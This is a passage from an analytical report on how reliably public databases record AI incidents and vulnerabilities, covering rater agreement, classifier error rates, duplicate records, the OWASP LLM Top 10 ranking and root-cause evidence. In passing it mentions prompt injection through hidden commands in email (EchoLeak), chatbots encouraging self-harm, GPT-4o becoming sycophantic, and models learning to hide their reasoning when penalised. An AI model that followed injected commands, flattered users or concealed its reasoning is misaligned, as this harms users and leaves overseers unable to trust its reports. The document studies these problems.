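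The table gives the average Cohen's kappa.

| Topic and judgement | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: harm occurred as specified | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: harm occurred as specified | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

People disagreed with each other fairly often, even though these questions are simpler than finding a technical cause. The model agreed with people on full matches more than people agreed with each other. It did much worse on whether a vehicle incident involved the specified harm, possibly because it had instructions to answer "indeterminate" when in doubt. If a person answered "false" to the same question, the two answers count as a disagreement about the harm but not about the full match, because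 neither answer makes a match.

The averages for the model come from only three pairings with a person on vehicles and four on chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and warn that it has negligible statistical power. One chatbot rater agreed with the model perfectly on full matches, perhaps because the model's answers had leaked to that person. If the average of 0.81 includes this pairing, the other three average about 0.75, which is still above the human figure but closer to it. Mengesha and colleagues also ran the model only once, so they can't tell whether it would give the same answers again.

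As with weakness labels, even strong agreement would not prove that the labels are right. By default, the model's input included only an entry's title, description and list of parties. If an editor has wrongly written in the description that training caused a failure, a model and a person who both rely on it will repeat the mistake. Reading the attached articles may not help, because reporters often work from the same company statement or wire story. To find shared errors, researchers would need evidence that neither rater used, such as a court's findings or the system's internal logs.

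Severity seems to produce more disagreement than the type of event. For MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten AIID incidents. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied. The severity figure covers 100 ratings, one per incident for each of ten types of harm. Many of those ratings were probably "no harm", which can lower kappa even when raters mostly agree, but 0.31 is still a weak basis for ranking incidents by severity.

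The two reviewers then settled their differences, and the tracker's team compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. Several models matched the agreed severity labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other's. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because a label agreed by two people should contain fewer individual mistakes than one person's label, which makes it easier to match.

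Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The team asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, it matched or beat the human figures on every set of labels, but the team tested them on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a fairer test later, on incidents set aside for that purpose.

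Most of this evidence comes from people close to the projects. Mylius and McGregor, for example, co-wrote the study with Mengesha and colleagues. They are open about its limits, but an outside team with more raters and a few hundred incidents would settle much more.

### Automatic collection at the OECD

According to the OECD, its monitor first uses a small language model to discard news events that seem unrelated to AI harm, then a larger one to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles about each event, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe one. This should correct some earlier mistakes, but it could also count a widely copied story several times.

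The model that writes the summary also fills in the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. When an event enters the monitor, the model works from three articles, chosen by how their outlets rank in their own countries. If a company publishes an explanation a week later, the summary won't include it unless somebody regenerates the summary. AIID editors can revise a description when new information changes the account of the harm or the AI's role, but the entry on Grok shows that they don't always do so.

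The two databases also group reports into events differently. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Lawsuits, official findings and company explanations often take months. The AIID treats a lawsuit or a regulator's decision as part of the original incident. South Korea's fine over the ChatGPT leak came four months later and has its own entry in the monitor, whereas AIID editors would attach it to Incident 516.

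Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for the United States, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The general stories may well be accurate and worth reading, but anyone who counts each entry as a separate event would get 77 events when the evidence supports three.

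Human editing reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The AIID had 12 matching entries for the same year. Six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three combined many cases or general warnings. One of the combined entries was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A language model estimated the number of people harmed in each entry, and the total for the year came to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that total came from two of the combined entries. An editor's decision to accept a statistic as an incident can therefore affect the total more than all the individual cases in the database.

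### What readers can check

Precision and recall measure how well a database selects its entries. Precision is the share of its entries that are real incidents, and recall is the share of real incidents that it contains. Neither the AIID nor the OECD appears to have published either figure. The OECD's description of its method is also inconsistent about how much the monitor collects, giving about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Precision would be fairly easy to estimate, since a few people could read a random sample of entries and their sources. Recall is harder to estimate because that requires an independent list of incidents. Such a list exists for some automated-vehicle crashes, which companies must report to the US road safety regulator, but not for most other harms.

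Comparing databases with each other is a poor way to check how they code harm and cause. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found only six compatible fields in the AIID and the AIAAIC repository: the identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. None is a separate field for harm or cause. Agarwal and Nene recommend regular audits for misclassified entries, which would be more useful than another taxonomy.

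The databases make few claims to certainty. The AIID lists developers, deployers and victims as "alleged", and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident's title summarises what sources support and is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause. The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify information from news outlets, and its analysis of the monitor's data is accurately titled *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

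Incident databases also link to their sources. A reader who doubts the title of Incident 645 can find another explanation in the attached article about hidden prompts. Microsoft's one-sentence CVE record for EchoLeak gives readers no comparable way to check it. Someone who downloads only the label columns of an incident database loses this advantage, because the label "AI" appears there without the word "allegedly" or a link to the source article.

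Under the 2026 rules, AIID editors should revise an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, and may reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection. They should also leave a note when they change which events an entry covers. But the rules apply mainly to new entries and to old ones that an editor is already revising. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of older entries to be a separate project, so a title written under looser rules can stay until someone takes on that project.

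## What counts and rankings built on the records can show

Mistakes in individual records often don't cancel out in a count of thousands, especially when the thing counted is rare, as records about attacks on AI models are. A reader can often catch a mistake in one record by following its links, but someone counting thousands can't check each one this way.

### How a 1% error can triple a total

In an invented example, a researcher has 128,000 CVE records, of which 640 (0.5%) concern attacks on models. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

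| | Attacks on models | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 576 | 1,274 | 1,850 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 126,086 | 126,150 |
| Total | 640 | 127,360 | 128,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged records are relevant. There are 199 unrelated records for every relevant one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them adds about two false matches per relevant record. The researcher would therefore report a share of 1.4%, nearly three times the true 0.5%.

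A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true share = (apparent share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives a true share of (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. But the false-flag rate has to be measured very accurately. If the researcher reads 1,000 unrelated records and finds 10 wrong flags, the real rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The lower rate gives a true share of about 1.1%, and the higher rate gives a negative number.

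Reading the flagged records is a better use of time. A random sample of 200 of them would probably show that between 25% and 38% of flags are correct, which implies a total of between 510 and 770 relevant records if the catch rate is known. The catch rate is hard to measure because only about one in 2,000 unflagged records is a missed case.

False flags also hide trends. If the true share doubled to 1%, the apparent share would rise only from 1.4% to 1.9%.

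Real collections of AI records have the same problem. Only 41 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues collected needed a language model to act. A classifier with the error rates above would find about 37 of the 41 and wrongly flag 28 others. Ma and colleagues sorted the records by hand because the records don't reliably show whether a model was involved.

### How many CVE records concern AI

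In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri and three co-authors (2025) made such a count, using AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI" (attacks on models). It then matched the attacks to the categories in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST.

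About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were classified as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of all records) concerned traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and the rest (0.52%, about 670 records) concerned attacks on models.

The abstract gives no error rates for the system, and even small errors could change the 0.52% figure substantially. If the agents wrongly flagged one in 400 unrelated records and caught 90% of the real attacks, nearly half of the 670 flagged records would be mistakes and the true share would be about 0.3%. Maugeri and co-authors recommend adding full advisories and related weakness entries in future, which suggests that the short CVE descriptions often gave the agents too little information.

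The definition of an AI vulnerability can change the total more than classification errors do. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 4.42% of all CVEs that year. They filtered records by keyword and had a language model check the matches. Just over half of the 6,086 records they found for 2018–2025 concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia drivers that many people install to play games. Without that category, the AI share for the whole period falls from 2.7% to 1.3%.

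Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found only four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all prompt injections, while Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 for the same year. Fluency Security looked for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and excluded what it called secondary tooling. Neither total means much without a definition of what was counted, which headlines that AI vulnerabilities have "surged" usually omit.

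Shifat and colleagues are among the few to measure an error rate on AI records. Of the 295 GitHub advisories they found using keywords such as "llm" and "langchain", 35 (12%) affected packages unrelated to language models, and another 34 affected packages with only a possible connection. These counts measure false matches but not the relevant advisories that the keywords missed.

Missing fields can distort rankings. Girnus and colleagues rank cross-site scripting as the most common weakness in AI products, but only 664 of their 6,086 records (11%) had a weakness label. Half of the records concern hardware, where they describe the flaws as mainly memory corruption. Yet the only memory-related weakness in their top ten is integer overflow, in tenth place. The labelled records are therefore probably not typical of the rest.

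The severity data have a similar gap, because nearly half of the records have no score. High and critical flaws make up 48.9% of the scored records and 26.2% of all records. One of the report's summary points wrongly gives 26.2% as the share of scored records.

### Testing the OWASP Top 10 against the records

OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models ranks risks mainly by expert vote, and companies use it to decide which defences to build first. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested whether public records support the ranking. Both are leaders of the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document.

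Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 entries and labelled 6,639 of them. Of the labelled entries, 6,297 came from the CVE List, GitHub's advisories and OSV, and the other 342 came from the AIAAIC repository of AI controversies. Lambros and Wilson call all of these "incidents", but about 95% are vulnerability records, which describe flaws rather than harm. Expel examined more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2%.

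Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each entry to one of 20 risk categories or marked it out of scope. Lambros and Wilson trusted a label more when all three agreed. To measure errors, they checked 323 labels by hand, and one reviewer judged 1,200 entries to create an answer key. Precision, the share of labels that were right, ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain risks to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings, which store text as numbers so software can search it by meaning.

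A corrected count is roughly the number of labels multiplied by precision and divided by recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. If 100 entries have a label with 13% precision, about 13 belong there. If the classifier finds only half the real cases, the true number is about 26. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian model, which replaces each of these figures with a range of plausible values. They drew 16,000 samples from it, giving every category a range of possible ranks. Their explanation is partly backwards. They write that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but it should reduce a count, and only low recall should increase it.

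The correction also depends on guesses. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall on the AIAAIC entries, so the model uses an assumed value of about 1%. Each correctly labelled entry then counts as about a hundred cases, so a few news stories can greatly affect the results. Nobody had measured precision on these entries either.

Agreement between the records and the experts was weak. A version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. The table shows the five largest disagreements.

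| Risk | Rank by expert vote | Rank from the records (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through tool interfaces | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

Both methods ranked disclosure of sensitive information near the top and three narrower risks near the bottom. The 2026 list combines the two rankings, with 75% of the weight on the vote. Under that formula, prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information were almost always in the top three. Excessive agency, supply chain risks and data poisoning followed in no clear order. The analysis could not determine any order among the last four risks, although the official list, published in August 2026, numbers them.

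Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records because defences stop most attacks. It could also rank low because companies fix hosted products without publishing a record, or because vendors such as NVIDIA oppose CVEs for most model behaviour. Misinformation, by contrast, ranks high largely because of AIAAIC's news stories about deepfakes, many of which could equally be classified as the use of AI as a weapon.

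The paper calls the expert ranking "robust" because using four other classifiers did not change it. But the experts ranked by vote, which doesn't depend on a classifier, so this test could only show that the ranking from the records is stable. The records ranking did closely match the answer key, with a rank correlation of 0.918 (the maximum is 1). However, three of the four classifiers were the same models that Lambros and Wilson describe as having originally labelled the records.

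The answer key also has problems. Its only reviewer, the project's author, first labelled each entry without seeing the models' votes and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus in only 553 of the 1,200 cases (46%). The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases or more, and may have been either correcting careless first readings or swayed by the votes.

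The paper is also inconsistent about irrelevant entries. One passage says the models marked 2,394 entries as out of scope, while another says the classifier never used that option, although about 38% of the entries in the answer key were out of scope.

Lambros and Wilson also applied the method to 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and it reproduced only 26% of the labels. They present this as modest corroboration, but it is better evidence that the labels depend heavily on who assigns them. The ranking from the records may justify a second look at misinformation, but it can't show that prompt injection is only the twelfth most important risk.

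### What gets noticed

Even if every record were labeled perfectly, the records would cover only the flaws and harms that somebody looked for and reported. In the Trend Micro data, AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues attribute the increase to Google's systematic audit of its TensorFlow library. The audit found flaws that already existed, so a company that checks its code carefully can look worse in the counts than one that never checks.

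The tools people use also affect which flaws they find. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* reports that flaws credited to AI tools are concentrated in areas such as memory corruption and cryptographic checks, and have little in common with the flaws attackers usually exploit. As more people search with AI, those kinds of flaws will make up a larger share of new records even if programmers make the same mistakes as before. The sharp rise in reports that participants described at the CVE Program's July forum is also poor evidence that software has become less safe. Some of the new reports, like the SQLite ones, describe flaws that don't exist.

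Bounties draw researchers towards particular products and severe flaws. Ma and colleagues chose their 230 components from the projects for which huntr pays rewards. Of the 41 flaws that needed a model to act, 51.2% were critical, a much higher share than among conventional flaws. The difference may reflect real danger, but researchers also have good reason to look for critical flaws where rewards are high. Rewards may also help explain why eight of 35 AI submissions (23%) to Trend Micro's own bounty programme were critical, compared with 11.1% of scored AI records in general.

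*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, notes that flaws in AI attract unusual attention, which discourages organisations from disclosing them. Several participants thought organisations might even avoid learning about their own vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't fully make up for this by reporting flaws themselves, because 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reports, according to Piao and colleagues.

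Incident databases depend on a different set of choices. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that an event must pass before it appears in one:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. A record of the harm exists and survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition.

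Losses compound at each step. If half of all events passed each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database. The real rates are unknown and vary with the kind of harm. A shocking answer from an American chatbot will probably reach the database if it spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, even if it harms far more people.

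At the time of the study, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 (84%) of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most submit stories they happen to read, although some use keyword alerts or translation tools. If one of them becomes interested in deepfakes, the number of recorded deepfake incidents may rise even if such incidents have not become more common.

### How much goes unrecorded

For a few harms, researchers can estimate the cases missing from the records using data on how many people use a product. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.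 Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to all chatbots, then multiplied by the share of bad answers, which they inferred from OpenAI's test results. That share fell from about 60% to 8% over the two years.

The result was about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For 2025, the OECD's monitor contained three individual cases.

The estimate shows that almost all conversations of this kind go unrecorded, which would be true even if it were a hundred times too high. It could be far off, because it assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT and that other companies' models respond about as well as OpenAI's. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a rate of under-reporting, because the estimate counts conversations, while the individual cases in the monitor involve suicide, murder or physical self-harm, which most bad answers presumably don't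 cause.

By this estimate, chatbot conversations became safer on average even as matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The share of conversations seeking this kind of support that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number of such conversations roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so more people received harmful answers. Incident counts combine the amount of use, the risk of each use and the chance that somebody reports the harm, and the counts alone can't separate them.

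For many harms, nobody has the figures needed to make an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, or if experts can't agree. They could not establish a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attempts usually go unreported.

### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. This holds if the missing cases outnumber the duplicates and false entries, which is almost certainly true of harmful conversations with chatbots. The monitor's 77 entries for 2025, even with duplicates, are far below any believable total.

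The argument is weaker for harms that the press and regulators follow closely. Suppose journalists report every death caused by a driverless taxi, and an automated database gives each death separate entries for the crash, the lawsuit and the settlement. Its total would be three times the true number, with no missing deaths to offset the excess. Mengesha and colleagues also describe the recorded harm as a "hard lower bound", but this holds only if every entry is real and each event appears only once.

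A lower bound also has to be a count of something specific. The AIID's minimum of 10,014 for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 comes almost entirely from a language model's reading of two general entries, so it is not a lower bound in the same sense as a count of confirmed cases.

If records are mislabeled, a database's total can be a lower bound on AI failures even when its count for one type of failure is not. For example, if editors blame training for failures that system prompts caused, the database may undercount AI failures overall but overcount training failures. A count is a lower bound on harm caused by AI only if there is evidence that AI contributed to each case, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) often has only an allegation.

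Lower bounds can't support rankings either. If one chatbot has harmed at least three people and another at least 12, the first may still have harmed more people.

### Databases that copy each other

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. Suppose one has 200 incidents, another has 150, and they share 100. The first contains two thirds of the incidents in the second. If the databases are independent, the first probably also contains about two thirds of all incidents, which implies a total of about 300.

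If the second database had copied 40 of the shared incidents from the first and would otherwise have missed them, its independent list would have 110 incidents, 60 of them shared, and the estimate would rise to about 367. Copying makes lists overlap more, which makes them look more complete than they are. The same happens if two databases draw on the same newspapers, as the AIID and the OECD's monitor largely do, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

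Vulnerability databases openly copy records from each other. Ma and colleagues found 1,489 matching records in GitHub's database, 550 in the NVD and 1,751 in OSV. These 3,790 records described only 2,888 different vulnerabilities, so adding the three totals would have overstated the number by 31%. Lambros and Wilson combined GitHub's advisories and OSV with the CVE List but do not explain how they handled duplicates. They also replaced the original identifiers with their own, which makes it hard for others to check for duplicates.

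Majumdar describes tools, released in 2026, that copy records from other sources into the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). Given a CVE number, they turn the matching NVD entry into an AVID report. They can also import case studies from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and an AI agent can draft a report from a single web address. These tools save contributors from filling in a long form, and they put useful information in one place. But a flaw's entries in the CVE List, the NVD and AVID may all rest on one finder's report, and its appearance in AVID doesn't mean that anyone tested it again.

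The first 58 reports in AVID's 2026 list all have CVE numbers in their titles. One is called "Microsoft Account Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability", which doesn't suggest any connection with AI. Thirty of the 58 are dated 20 March 2025, so a chart of reports over time would appear to show a spike in AI failures that day. The CVE numbers at least make it easy to remove duplicates when combining AVID with other vulnerability databases.

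At least 51 consecutive AVID reports concern one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Somebody ran an automated scanner on it, and each test has its own report. These reports contain original evidence, but a ranking of models by number of reports would place this one near the top mainly because somebody chose to scan it.

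## What can be learned from the records, and what would improve them

People use public records to warn users, look for patterns, find out why a system failed and decide who should be held accountable. These uses require different levels of accuracy, so a record can be good enough for a warning but useless for finding a cause.

### What each use requires

A warning has to identify a real flaw, the right product and version, and something the user can do. The copies of the redis-py record listed different bug types, but a developer only needed to know which version to install. False alarms are also tolerable when repairs are quick. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One pointed out that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Customers of a hosted service have nothing to install, so they would benefit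 most from knowing when the service was vulnerable. They could then search their logs for that period.

Someone looking for patterns can accept mistakes in individual records if the error rate stays about the same across the groups or years they compare, but the rate may not be that stable in AI records. At most three of the 18 advisories that Shifat and colleagues linked to prompt injection carried the weakness label for it. If CNAs learn to use that label consistently, the count of labelled prompt injections could rise at least sixfold even if the flaws become no more common.

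Finding the cause of a failure requires evidence that points to one layer of the system and counts against the others. If investigators pick the wrong layer, the wrong people will be asked to fix it. Assigning responsibility also requires knowing who controlled the layer, what they knew and which precautions were reasonable. In the Grok case, xAI did not explain how one person could edit the prompt unnoticed, which matters more for responsibility than what the prompt said. A public record can help a regulator decide where to start an investigation, but it is a poor substitute for one because it often relies on the account of a finder or company with an interest in the outcome.

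### The evidence an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain how to investigate failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. They sort possible causes into three groups. "System factors" are present every time the agent runs, and include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools. "Contextual factors" are specific to the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. "Cognitive errors" describe where the agent went wrong. It may have overlooked an input, misinterpreted it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The researchers use these terms to describe observable behaviour and don't assume agents think like people.

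One failure can have causes in all three groups, and each suggests a different repair. After a prompt injection, a company could block the malicious website, improve the scaffolding's checks on incoming text, or both. A database field that allows only one main cause, such as the machine-labelled field in the AI Incident Database (AIID), hides the choice between these repairs.

To test these possibilities, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

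- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of the model and each component around it, with times and any reasoning the model wrote down.
- **System details** include the exact version and settings, the documentation and a history of changes. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the system so they can rerun the failure.
- **Information about tools** covers which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, what they returned and any errors.

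Public records supply these unevenly.

| Evidence | CVE records for open-source software | CVE records for hosted products | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that triggered the failure | Sometimes, in linked attack code | Sometimes, in the finder's own account | Extracts in news reports |
| System prompt | In the code, if the project supplies one | Rarely | Only if the company publishes it |
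| Logs and written reasoning | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Exact version | Usually | Rarely | Usually just a product name |
| What the repair changed | Usually, in a public patch | Rarely | Only if the company explains it |
| Tools and permissions | In the code and documentation | Partly, in the finder's account | Rarely |

Ezell and colleagues conclude that the AIID, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the OECD's monitor lack all three kinds of information. For example, in the AIID's entry on Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, annotators working from public information gave the technical cause as "distributional bias". An investigator with internal evidence might be able to trace such a bias further back, for instance to the developer's instructions to the people who rated the model's answers.

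Public information about EchoLeak doesn't show whether Copilot's model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. Microsoft might need to mark outside text more clearly in the first case, and train the model to give such text less authority in the second. Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's repair. This evidence would also help them judge whether the repair was adequate.

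Even complete logs would not always show why a system failed. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and developers who penalise bad reasoning in training can accidentally teach the model to hide it. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4o and still wasn't sure why the model had become sycophantic.

Logs also contain private information, and companies delete them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. Many incidents become public only through a lawsuit months later, when the logs may be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the incident report, keeping the full logs for investigators, and storing them for longer when an agent does risky work such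 as handling money. The public would then depend on the investigators, which is better than depending only on the company.

### What people with internal records agree on

Two studies of AI cloud services suggest how much better internal records might be than public ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's incident database, which contains root causes, repair steps and engineers' discussions. Two of the researchers independently sorted incidents by root cause and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents on a platform that runs language models and reported a kappa of 0.89. By comparison, Mengesha and colleagues' raters averaged 0.56 and 0.68 when judging whether public AIID entries matched a description,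 which should be an easier task.

But the two raters at Microsoft were sorting diagnoses that somebody else had written, not finding causes themselves, because Chen and colleagues included only incidents that already had a detailed root-cause analysis. They also labelled the incidents in several rounds, with meetings to settle differences, and reported the round with the best agreement. The paper omits the number of incidents because of company policy, so readers can't work out a margin of error.

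The other kappa was calculated from a second labelling of just 31 incidents, and its 95% interval is 0.75 to 1.00. It probably reflects two disagreements, and a third would have lowered it to about 0.83. There were only four broad categories, and incidents with several causes were labelled by the one that came first in the summary. This rule helps raters agree, but the first cause in a summary need not be the most important.

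The studies show that different people can classify an incident the same way when the record includes a diagnosis and the categories have clear rules. Incident databases could adopt clearer rules without any new access. As with the AIID's labels, agreement doesn't show that the diagnoses were right, because if an engineer had made a mistake, both raters would have copied it. The studies also don't isolate the effect of access, because the rules, the broad categories and the choice of well-documented incidents could all have raised the kappa.

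Most of these incidents were also service failures, which leave clearer traces than bad answers do. About 60% of the incidents Ranganathan and colleagues studied came from the software that runs the model, often because a request timed out, and 74% produced the same server error code. A flattering answer from GPT-4o would have reached the user without an error code. The study's categories would not have separated the layers either, because they group "invalid output" with faulty weights and misconfigured settings.

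Chen and colleagues also show that causes are hard to find even for a service's own staff. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services, and staff had to pass many of the incidents from one team to another. Engineers under time pressure often restored an earlier version or used another quick fix, so an outsider who inferred the cause from the repair would often have been wrong. Code bugs, for example, caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of the repairs were changes to code.

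Researchers could test the effect of access more fairly by giving one group of raters the public record of an incident and another group the internal evidence. They could then compare both groups' answers with causes that engineers had confirmed by reproducing the failure.

### Whether CVE records only name flaws

Some critics of CVE records may expect too much of them. At the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a naming system. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable added that a record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't establish whether an organisation should fix it first. To decide that, the organisation needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach it on its network. One could also argue that a naming system doesn't have to explain what caused a vulnerability, although the forum's notes don't attribute that view to any speaker.

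The identifier "CVE-2025-32711" lets people discuss EchoLeak without confusion, even though they disagree about its severity and weakness type. CVE identifiers are useful as names, but the number of CVE records does not measure danger.

The defence that CVE is only a list of names is weaker for errors in the other fields, because the CVE Program encourages people to use those fields. Its rules ask for a type or cause, although a CNA may now leave it unspecified for a time. OpenSSF's *Vulnerability Enumeration Conundrum* (2025), from a foundation for open-source security, describes CVE as the "what" behind a problem and CWE as the "why". MITRE promotes root-cause labels for analysing trends, such as the frequency of memory errors relative to injection. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), root-cause labelling was one of the main topics for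 more than 250 participants.

People also make decisions based on these fields. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, traces NVD data into security assessments of cloud services for the US government, scans for companies that handle payment cards, and purchasing checklists. An auditor who sees only a scanner's output may think a flaw is still open after the vendor has fixed it. CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE* also notes that companies and governments still depend on the NVD. A wrong version number can make a supplier fail a check, whatever CVE's original purpose was.

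If a record is only meant to name a vulnerability, it can leave out the cause, but it still has to name the right product, and any cause it gives has to be correct. The original record for dirk1983's web interface called it "ChatGPT", and readers blamed OpenAI.

### Better reports from finders

Some errors begin with a report that omits basic facts. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product in order to fix a problem. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

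The researchers built an open-source form, FLARE-AI, to collect more of the information recipients need. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions relevant to the case. The finder can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases.

FLARE-AI could do most to reduce errors about the affected product. Because it accepts any kind of flaw, it would also give people somewhere to report harmful output, which many vendors exclude from their disclosure policies. Security researchers who tried early versions complained that "unknown" options were missing. The designers added them, so people filing reports should have to guess less.

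The form can't establish which layer failed, because a finder usually sees only the output. It could make both real and invented flaws easier to submit. Sending one report to several databases could also add to the duplicates that already look like independent evidence. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or helps recipients handle reports faster.

### Root-cause reports under EU law

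Developers have much of the evidence that finders lack. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, gives more detail on what to report. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which asks for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors behind them. The final code, published in July 2025, keeps both requirements.

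This proposal targets wrongly recorded causes more directly than the others do. A company would have to explain to an authority which outputs caused the harm and what produced them, and a vague word such as Google's "tuning" should not be enough. The authority could also ask for evidence that journalists would not get.

However, the duty covers only serious incidents, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, so Gemini's historical pictures would probably not have qualified. The provider of a model may not have the logs if another company built the product in which the model failed. Ezell and colleagues also worry that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse incidents in depth. When they wrote in 2025, the EU had not explained how to carry out a root-cause analysis.

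Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody has a mandate to publish these reports, which is the main problem for readers of public records. As a result, the authorities could know the right cause of an incident while the AIID kept the wrong one. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. Even a one-line public statement of which layer failed, with the reason for that conclusion, would let editors correct their entries.

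### Audits and the NVD's redesign

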